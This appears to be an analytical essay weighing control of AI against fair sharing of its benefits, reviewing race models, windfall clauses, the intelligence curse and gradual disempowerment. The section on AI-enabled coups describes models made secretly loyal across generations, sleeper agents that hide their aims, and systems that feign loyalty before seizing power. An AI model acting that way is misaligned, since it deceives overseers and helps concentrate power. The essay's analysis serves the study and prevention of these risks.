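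The third argument is that aligned AI could help design the institutions that sharing needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise it as an objection to their own view: a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can be asked to solve people's other problems, so people need to prepare only for alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning in many cases. For example, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value if AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously.

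A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* says that an aligned superintelligence wouldn't enable authoritarianism, more or less by definition. That is true only if "aligned" means aligned with everyone's good, not just with whoever owns the system. This broader definition makes fair sharing part of alignment, which gives engineers a much harder problem to solve first.

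Advice also helps only people who want to follow it. A superintelligence could draft an excellent law for Malaysia's fund, and the parliament could still vote it down. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, government officials could already listen to impartial experts, but they choose advisers partly for loyalty and personal acquaintance. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that vested interests and economic structures hold countries back on climate change more than any lack of technology does.

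### Decisions that come before the help does

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main reply to the objection is that some people may try to seize power with intermediate-level AI, long before anyone has a superintelligence to consult. The two writers think this danger probably comes earlier than an AI takeover, since a takeover is surely easier when the AI systems are helping willing humans who already have some power. If the attempt succeeds, asking a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power won't work, because the people who seized power will control it.

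They also describe how such a group could make its position last. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but automated armies and bureaucracies would remove that dependence. A regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged, as religions have done with scriptures. Two governments could build a machine that would enforce their treaty indefinitely, even after both regretted signing it. In the calculation, this kind of lock-in pushes r towards zero and removes most of the advantage that irreversibility gives to control.

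The public may also have more influence now than it will later, because refusing to work gives people less leverage once machines can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this to AI researchers, who could together refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They will lose most of this influence once AI automates their research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want rivals to settle terms before anyone knows who will win. For example, suppose a country has a 20% chance of being first to superintelligence and its rival has an 80% chance. They could agree in advance that the winner will give the loser a share of the benefits equal to the loser's chance of winning. Both might sign if each extra slice of the benefits matters less to them than the one before, as it does when the value of a share is its square root.

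| | Weaker country | Stronger country |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement: everything or nothing | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Agreement: a certain 20% or 80% | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Both countries gain by agreeing to share before either wins. But if the stronger country waits and wins, it holds everything, which it values at 1. Sharing would reduce that to 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the same holds within a country. Virtually everyone in the United States might now support rules against one small group taking complete control of the government, but that consensus will weaken as it becomes clearer who could be in the group. Enforcement is difficult because a winner with overwhelming power might break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very challenging, though they hope AI could help.

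Institutions are also slow. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed that up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and note that the last significant one has been in force for nearly 60 years. Officials and chief executives stay in their posts for years, so people appointed today may still be in charge when the most powerful systems arrive.

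MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if its developer has told it both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders, and the president then orders something that may be unconstitutional. They grant that working out what to align AI with is secondary to being able to align it at all. But somebody has to decide how the AI should handle such conflicts before it is in use, and that decision affects how easily one person could seize power with its help.

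Acting early also has risks. Stein-Perlman worried that a badly designed constitution for superintelligence, or a poor plan that became the default, could rule out better futures. A wealth fund with a fixed list of beneficiaries might be as hard to change as the monopoly it was meant to prevent. These risks are a reason to choose carefully which decisions to make now. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave some problems for later, such as most of those that advanced nanotechnology will raise. For Malaysia's fund, the size of the dividend can probably wait until there are profits to divide. The state's legal right to a share is harder to postpone, because a host country usually has the most bargaining power before a foreign company has invested.

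Stein-Perlman expected that decisions made before an intelligence explosion would mostly determine how people use superintelligence. He offered this as a judgement, and neither he nor MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how likely an early lock-in is. Their arguments show that "control first, sharing later" assumes people will still be free to choose later. These arguments give no reason to postpone work on control.

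### Economic pressure and safety

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI is unlikely to serve human wellbeing if it comes out of an economy that pursues endless growth, so fixing the economy would be part of solving alignment. This reverses the usual order, in which solving safety comes first. They call for an economy that aims at enough for everyone within environmental limits. They suggest three ways in which the economy makes AI less safe, and the evidence for each is different.

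In the first, the AI acquires the economy's goal. O'Neill and colleagues write that developing AGI in a growth-oriented economy would mean training it "to pursue exponential growth as a goal". They cite no experiment that shows this. A company can seek profit while training a model to write correct code, without the model acquiring profit as a goal. They also blame misalignment on optimisation, meaning the relentless pursuit of a single objective. Their example is Bostrom's paperclip machine, but a workers' cooperative could build that machine by mistake just as a corporation could.

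Competition is a more plausible route. O'Neill and colleagues describe the big AI companies as locked in an arms race, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey of 272 experts, likewise states that a developer who slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone. The experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks. These are informed judgements about incentives. They concern rivalry between developers more than how a society divides its income, since two companies could still race even if all citizens owned them equally.

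The third route runs through public institutions and bears most directly on sharing. O'Neill and colleagues say that AI misinformation weakens institutions, which in turn makes safety oversight worse. They also list concentration of power and the erosion of democracy among the factors that could reduce a society's capacity to manage technological shocks. This is plausible, since a regulator needs money and political backing to inspect a powerful company. But they cite only one article for the link from misinformation to weaker oversight, a paper in *The Lancet Planetary Health* whose lead author, Felix Creutzig, is also one of their co-authors, and they describe no case in which it happened.

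Their own analyses are relevant to how fast AI is changing and what people might lose, but don't show whether economic pressure lowers safety. In the first, they fit growth curves to indicators of AI progress and find, for instance, that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled about every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024. In the second, they draw five scenarios for world income up to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. In the third, they compare job satisfaction with exposure to automation in 417 occupations. On data from 2013, the most automatable jobs were the least satisfying. On data from 2023, this pattern weakens or even reverses, because language models can also do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. A direct test of whether economic pressure lowers safety would compare the safety spending or accident records of developers under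 different owners, or of the same developers before and after a rival appeared.

Some evidence even suggests that growth can improve safety. Richer societies tend to spend more on safety, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research finding that they also go to war less often and become more likely to democratise. But while growth could lead voters to demand more caution, competition could lead companies to exercise less.

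The proposed remedies would affect C and D differently. Turning AI companies into nonprofits with collective ownership might raise both, while a job guarantee or a basic income would mainly raise D. O'Neill and colleagues also want developers to prefer specialised tools to systems that act on their own, which might raise C without increasing anyone's share. In the example above, a ten-point increase in D also had to raise C by four points to match work on control itself. An effect of that size is conceivable given their argument, but they do not estimate it.

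### Whether the concerns compete for attention

Even if safety and sharing are compatible goals, they could compete for the public's attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate handles risk, quotes the editorial as an example of critics' attempts to set aside the question of existential risk. If warnings of doomsday do distract people, those who campaign for control of AI could be unintentionally weakening support for sharing.

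Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

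As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale of 1 to 5. The distraction claim concerns the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
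| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large, and the adjustment allows for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Six of the seven effects are positive, but only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one negative effect, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The effect on perceived impact was slightly positive in the larger third study, but that study wasn't an exact repetition of the second. It had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement instead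 of one of each kind.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of campaigning, or about how a government or foundation divides its budget. A commenter on LessWrong also noted that the result applies in only one direction, so worry about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction.

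Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has said that he was wrong about it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying that the argument has failed both for the opinions of individuals and for the influence of advocacy coalitions. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he has seen safety groups and ethics groups benefit from each other's work despite a general unwillingness to cooperate. The post agrees with him about everyday harms but finds a real conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing concentrated power, because remedies for one can make the other harder to prevent. For example, a government that limits advanced AI to one closely guarded project has fewer systems to watch but creates a more dangerous monopoly.

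Surveys of specialists give different results depending on the question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from people who had recently published AI research. They asked each person what one thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), and 7.1% of answers mentioned jobs. Alignment and control (4.0%), concentration of power (3.9%) and inequality (3.8%) were almost level, and existential risk was at 3%. When given separate statements, a large majority agreed that some members of the public would benefit more than others and that some would suffer more.

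The 3% comes from a question about people's greatest worry, so it doesn't show how likely they think the other dangers are. O'Donovan and colleagues nonetheless take it as evidence that existential risk gets too much attention. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers did ask for probabilities, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as human extinction. In the same survey, 71% expressed substantial or extreme concern about worsening inequality, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as forecasters and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. Only about 7.6% of the people invited to their own survey started it, and those who did may not be typical.

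The MIT survey asked experts to estimate, for each of 24 risks, the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. The chance stayed above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The experts thus saw serious risks to both safety and the sharing of benefits. But the survey counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, alongside a million deaths or the collapse of democratic norms, so its scale is too coarse to compare permanent loss of control with a very unequal economy. None of these surveys asked how good a controlled but unequal world would be, although the choice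 between control and sharing can depend on that judgement.

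## How AI under human control could still benefit only a few

By definition, an aligned AI system tries to do what its principals intend, which may not benefit anyone else. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call the people whose goals a system serves its alignment target. They explain that the system gives no weight to the goals of people outside that group, so alignment itself doesn't limit how badly those people may fare. If the target is an AI company's board, a perfectly aligned system will help the board move profits beyond the reach of the Malaysian tax office. In theory, a target that includes everyone whose interests count morally would solve the problem. But someone has to choose that target, and anyone who can retrain the system can narrow it again.

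Tractors and laptops also serve only their owners, but the owners still share some of the gains because they need people to operate the machines, buy the products and keep public order. Advanced AI could remove those needs while obeying every instruction its owners gave it.

### When investing in people stops paying

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would replace staff gradually. They would stop hiring juniors, lay off more people at the next downturn, and then replace managers from the lowest level up as the systems improved. A firm that refused to replace its staff would lose business to competitors that did.

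The same change weakens the state's financial reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. In an invented example, schooling costs 100,000 per pupil and raises the pupil's lifetime earnings by 500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back 150,000, a gain of 50,000. If AI cuts the increase in earnings to 100,000, the treasury gets back 30,000 and loses 70,000 per pupil. The government may be richer than ever from taxing AI companies and can easily afford the school, but it no longer gains financially by building one. Drago and Laine use the same reasoning to answer people who expect teaching jobs to survive because parents will want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the jobs also depend on someone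 funding the school.

They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of states that live off oil or minerals, although those states have varied widely in how they treat their citizens. They also suggest watching for it by tracking where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If AI companies and their largest customers supplied most of a state's revenue, the state would depend far less on its people's work.

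In their view, a basic income would not remove the problem. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund one could fall behind countries that didn't, so competition between states would push the payment down.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a missing incentive to actual neglect. A state with no financial reason to run schools also has little financial reason to care about their cost once it is rich enough. In the invented example, the loss of 70,000 per pupil matters less each time output doubles. So the curse also depends on something else, such as fierce competition between states or rulers who don't care what happens to the public. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia, and they reject the view that the outcome is inevitable. Citizens who have lost their value as taxpayers might also still be able to vote a government out, if it has to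 obey the result.

### When a coup needs no soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a leader might use AI to seize power. Dictators have to fear desertion by soldiers and officials, who can also stop a power grab before it succeeds. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of getting past all of them. If machines that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the chance rises to about 59% (0.9^5).

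Military and government AI systems need not be obedient by default. Forethought expects developers to face pressure to make these systems follow the law, but describes how that pressure could fail. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads a country to rush robot soldiers into service before anyone has settled whether they should obey the law or the leader when the two conflict, a problem MacAskill and Moorhouse raised. In some situations, the robots would carry out a head of state's illegal orders. A coup wouldn't require replacing the whole army with robots, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

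A plotter could also hide the loyalty. If the head of an AI company had replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems, that person could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the next, until an army bought a system that had it. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged this kind of deception basic and easy to detect, but expected detection to become much harder if the company's own AI was far better than the auditors'.

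Finally, a few people could have much better AI than everyone else. Companies will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design and advanced hacking, for safety reasons. Executives and senior officials may be able to demand access anyway. Once AI systems do the research, few other people will need access or know what the systems can do.

AI could benefit only a few people even if humans never lose control of it. If engineers succeed at alignment, a leader can have systems aligned to one person. If they fail without noticing, the leader may attempt a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed until the systems seized power for themselves. After a successful coup with obedient systems, strikes would have little effect, and the ruler could replace even the original supporters.

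Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and making sure that no single person can direct enough military AI to seize power. It also recommends that governments buy military systems from several suppliers. This matters because twenty officers provide at least partly separate checks, while twenty copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply, and retraining that model once removes all twenty checks. In Forethought's judgement, such measures could make the risk very low, but it gives no estimate. But armies now design AI to follow instructions and leave legal questions to human operators. To replace soldiers who could refuse orders with AI that can do the same, armies would have to accept that it will sometimes disobey a commander who insists that an order is lawful.

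### Drift without a rebellion

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without anyone plotting it or any AI going rogue. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today because people steer these systems, both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because coffee drinkers have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work themselves.

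If AI takes over people's work, their wages shrink and their spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to represent their citizens. Voters could try to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. AI-made culture may also change what people want, and each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

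The process can start before AI is able to do the work well. If people expect AI to do accounting, they have less reason to train as accountants and firms have less reason to train them, so both invest elsewhere and automation arrives sooner. Current laws also favour AI, because employers must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions for human workers but not for AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich through shares or public transfers but have less and less say in economic decisions, until almost all economic activity goes toward running AI systems. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is booming. For example, a Malaysian could receive the whole dividend of 2056 under relative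 disempowerment and still have no influence over what AI systems do next.

This makes it hard to say whether distribution or control has failed. The three accounts differ most in who could still reverse the outcome.

| | Does each AI system obey its owner? | Who could reverse the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence curse | Yes | Governments and large owners |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes, if the systems are aligned | The new ruler |
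| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly | Possibly nobody |

If a few owners or officials could restore everyone's share of the benefits but choose not to, the problem is distribution. In gradual disempowerment, an owner who tries to restore human oversight loses to competitors who don't, so the owners together cannot stop the process even if every system does what its owner asks. This has the same practical effect as a control failure, although no single system meets the definition of one.

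*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, lists the displacement of human labour under "gradual loss of control" and describes it as unintentional and caused by many systems at once. In its example, people lose their jobs to AI and then cannot afford to survive. The suggested response includes meeting people's economic needs, which makes redistribution one remedy for loss of control.

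### Whether better alignment helps a dictator

A would-be dictator needs AI that carries out long plans reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment work, which reduces the risk of an AI takeover, also helps to produce such AI. They examine the methods that companies use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces most of the human judges with a model that applies written principles. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for instance to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power.

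Companies use these methods to make models harmless as well as helpful, and harmlessness training hinders a dictator. But a small amount of further training can undo it, and a model's designers have the access to do this. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its methods make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Corrigibility, the willingness of a system to let people correct or repurpose it, shows the conflict most clearly. It guards against an AI that keeps pursuing the wrong goal, but it also lets whoever seizes control of the AI give it a new goal.

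Some methods avoid the trade-off. Research on robustness tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which can make the system harder to trick, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no direct route from that work to dictatorship. However, a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be hard to fix. They think rules and institutions have an even better chance of making both takeover and misuse less likely, for example through outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less pressure to race. They review only a few techniques, measure none of the effects and call the matter "necessarily speculative".

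If the trade-off is real, whether it outweighs the benefit of alignment depends on how bad the unequal world would be. The earlier calculation used an 80% chance that people keep control of AI, a 40% chance of broad sharing if they do, and v for the value of the unequal world. If an alignment method raises the chance of control to 90%, it does more good than harm as long as the chance of sharing falls by less than the amount in this table.

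| Value of the unequal world (v) | Largest fall in the chance of sharing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.6 points |
| 0 | 4.4 points |
| −0.5 | 0.7 points |

Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is worse than losing control to machines should therefore look very closely at which alignment methods they support, while someone who expects only a more unequal version of today's world can accept methods with considerable drawbacks. Leaving AI misaligned would not be a dependable defence against dictators in either case, because a leader could fail to notice the misalignment and attempt a coup anyway.

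Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment can never be finished. People disagree about what they want and change their minds, and AI systems may themselves change what people want, so there is no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, proofs from computer science show that no general procedure can determine, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it meets that target. And even if a single system met its target, a group of such systems might not. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic, an AI company, gives its Claude models. Groups of these models achieved business goals more effectively than single models did but scored worse on ethics.

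The claim that alignment is insufficient has better support than the claim that it is unsolvable. Although it has been proved that no method can check every program, engineers may still be able to establish what they need to know about a particular one, and Großmann accepts that narrow problems are solvable under restricted conditions. The evidence on groups of AI systems is also limited, because none of the cited studies established that the individual systems were perfectly aligned to begin with. Most of the harms at issue are side effects of many systems interacting rather than unequal shares of the benefits, but one is relevant to how benefits are shared. AI makes it easy to send a public body thousands of comments, applications or legal filings, which could overwhelm the institutions through which citizens make demands. Großmann concludes that governments should strengthen institutions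 now, because a solution to alignment may never come.

### Transfers and votes

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that the fear of neglect may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour the market values little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people pay for this partly because others would punish them if they didn't. A taxpayer who cheats faces courts funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would face the same courts. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this arrangement from lasting indefinitely.

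This is good evidence that a society can support people who produce nothing it can sell, but weaker evidence that it would support nearly everyone in the same way. Pensioners vote, most of them used to work, and today's workers expect to become pensioners. Transfers to people who have been severely disabled since birth are a closer precedent, because neither past nor future work explains them, but such people are a small minority in a country that still depends on everyone else's labour. Trammell and Ho give no figures for these transfers. They understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than a carefully balanced game among the wealthy.

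Voters could demand that guarantee, and perhaps much more. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for leaving this out. In those accounts, he says, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that expectations about AI can change events as they do in a bank run, where customers who expect the bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who believe that AI will take their livelihoods may organise against it before it does, and politicians may respond before the economic change is complete. He expects such pressure to make the path of AI branch or even reverse, and thinks the conflict over AI's expected arrival could do as much damage as AI itself.

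Kulveit and colleagues consider opposition but expect it to lose, because companies will be able to outspend it and countries that slow down will fall behind. Neither side estimates how strong the opposition would be. History supports Jedlička's claim that people have often redirected technologies, but the mechanisms he describes show only that the future could differ from the forecast. They don't show that it would be fairer, since a backlash might lead to a wealth fund or put a strongman in power.

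Voting protects against some of these dangers better than others. A democratic majority can order a government to keep funding schools that no longer pay for themselves, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Votes can help against a coup only before it happens, while people still run the offices that count the votes and the army that has to respect the result. A majority that wants a more secure income therefore has reason to decide early what form that income should take.

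### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho compare redistribution schemes by how much control each gives citizens over the capital that produces the income, and they set aside the question of how much a state should redistribute.

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing; robot-owners choose to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
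| Public wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with any votes attached |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own shares and a device that can stop or destroy particular equipment |

For Malaysia, a fund that owns shares in AI companies has an important advantage over a basic income paid for by taxing them. If a company moves its profits abroad, the tax revenue may disappear, but the fund keeps its claim to dividends. Shares therefore make it easier to collect the money, although Malaysia would still depend on foreign governments and courts to respect its claim.

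The order isn't strict. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of citizens with a few shares each, most of whom would never attend a shareholder meeting. But the fund also gives the state more power, which is a serious drawback if the worry is that the state will stop caring about its citizens. Individual shares spread that risk better. Schemes can also restrict what they give, for instance by providing non-voting shares or forbidding people to sell them.

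Trammell and Ho offer several reasons why a state might provide capital directly instead of paying everyone cash and letting those who want security buy shares. People used to living on wages may save too little for a world without wages. Widely held capital may also protect people who own none, by making it harder for the richest to dominate politics. And large investors can buy stakes in private companies that small investors can't, so a fund may get its members better returns.

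Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches sound cartoonish, but include them on the list to show what real control over a machine would mean. A strike works because workers can stop production, and a switch would let people who no longer work do the same. It would also give citizens back some of the power to refuse that they lose when AI replaces soldiers and officials. However, blackmailers or hackers could use the switches to shut down a hospital's power supply, and anyone planning a coup would try to disable the switches first. If the switches did work, they could also stop a machine that had escaped its owner's control, so a measure meant to share power would make AI safer too.

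### Keeping a share of influence

Widely held capital would need much less protection if a more hopeful argument is right. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption," named after proofs about games in which one player borrows the other's best strategy. He proposed that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. The reasoning extends to rival groups of people. If everyone can have AI that serves them faithfully and costs little more than AI that doesn't, an ambitious billionaire gets no special advantage from AI, because anyone can tell their own AI to invest and negotiate just as well. Each group then keeps roughly the share of influence it started with. Drago and Laine hope for something similar when they propose aligning AI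 directly to individual users.

Christiano presented it as an assumption and listed ways it could fail. One is that alignment could be expensive. Suppose a public fund and a private trust start with equal capital and reinvest everything. The trust earns 20% a year, but the fund earns 18% because it pays for safer systems. After 30 years, the fund's share of their combined capital has fallen from 50% to 38%.

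Spending reduces the fund's share even more. Suppose both earn 20%, but the fund pays half of its returns to citizens as dividends and the trust pays out nothing. The fund then grows by 10% a year, and after 30 years it holds about 7% of the combined capital, even though it has grown more than seventeenfold and the citizens are far richer than they were. This is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it results from the payments that spread the benefits broadly. A fund could avoid it by paying out less, or a government could tax the trust.

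The assumption also fails if one group can get AI that others can't, as in a coup by people with exclusive access, or if attack is easier than defence. People need food and breathable air, unlike AI systems. A ruthless group may also be willing to threaten things that others cannot bear to lose, and a careful investor's strategy would not protect against such a threat.

Even where the assumption holds, it preserves the starting shares, so people who start with nothing still have nothing. Most people's economic influence today comes from their work. If they own no capital when AI makes that work nearly worthless, even the best investment strategy won't help them, because they will have nothing to invest. This is a reason to give people capital before wages fall.

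## Race models: what sharing the winnings does to safety

The division of AI's gains may also affect how carefully developers build AI. A company that expects to lose everything if a rival finishes first has a reason to skip precautions. That reason is weaker if the company would share in the rival's gains. In most formal models of such races, a smaller gap between what the winner and loser receive makes the race safer. How much safer depends on who receives the shared money, and sometimes on whether the developers care about those recipients.

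### Enmity and the choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI counts. It works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

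Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve any hatred, since a company whose shares would become worthless after a rival's win has high enmity even if its staff admire the rival. (The model leaves out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.)

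The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

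s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Enmity and the number of teams both appear in the denominator, so raising either one lowers safety.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is 0.3 at an enmity of 1 and 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5.

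The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column. Adding teams raises it in these cases, although Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because teams take more risks when they know they are weak or that a rival is close. Risk also falls as µ rises, since skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little.

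### A worked decision

Suppose one of two teams is fully careful. If the second team is too, it wins half the time, and its expected payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − e), or 1 − 0.5e. If cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (1 − e), or 0.93 − 0.3e. The second team would therefore gain from cutting safety only if e were greater than 0.35.

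At an enmity of 0.5, a careful team has an expected payoff of 0.75 and can raise it to 0.78 by cutting corners on safety. The rival has the same incentive. If both cut corners, their odds of winning are even again, but one race in ten ends in disaster and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.675. If a credible promise to share lowers enmity to 0.3, being careful becomes the better choice, with an expected payoff of 0.85 compared with 0.84 for cutting corners.

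That calculation assumes a careful rival. If the rival has already cut its safety to 0.9, a careful team wins only 30% of the time. It does better by cutting its own safety too, unless enmity is below about 0.17.

| Enmity | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Be careful | Be careful |
| 0.17 to 0.35 | Be careful | Cut |
| Above 0.35 | Cut | Cut |

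In the middle range, a promise to share is enough only if each team also trusts the other to be careful.

### Who would sign a windfall clause

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the 2013 model. Under a windfall clause, an idea from *The Windfall Clause* (2019), AI companies commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. The winner gives a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Companies value donated money less than money they keep, and "donation enmity", written d here, measures by how much. At d = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money, and at d = 1 it is worth nothing to them. The clause changes enmity to

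e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

When enmity (e) starts at 0.5 and d is 0.4, pledging half the prize lowers enmity to about 0.31, which is enough to reverse the decision in the worked example. The smallest pledge that reverses it is about 42% of the prize, or about 76% if enmity starts at 1.

None of this money goes to the losing company. The pledge works because both companies get some satisfaction from the donation whoever wins, so they have less reason to compete over who makes it. If d is 1, the fraction in the formula equals 1, and even a very large pledge changes nothing. Donations from the winner to Malaysia's fund, for example, would make this race safer only if the developers saw some value in Malaysians having the money.

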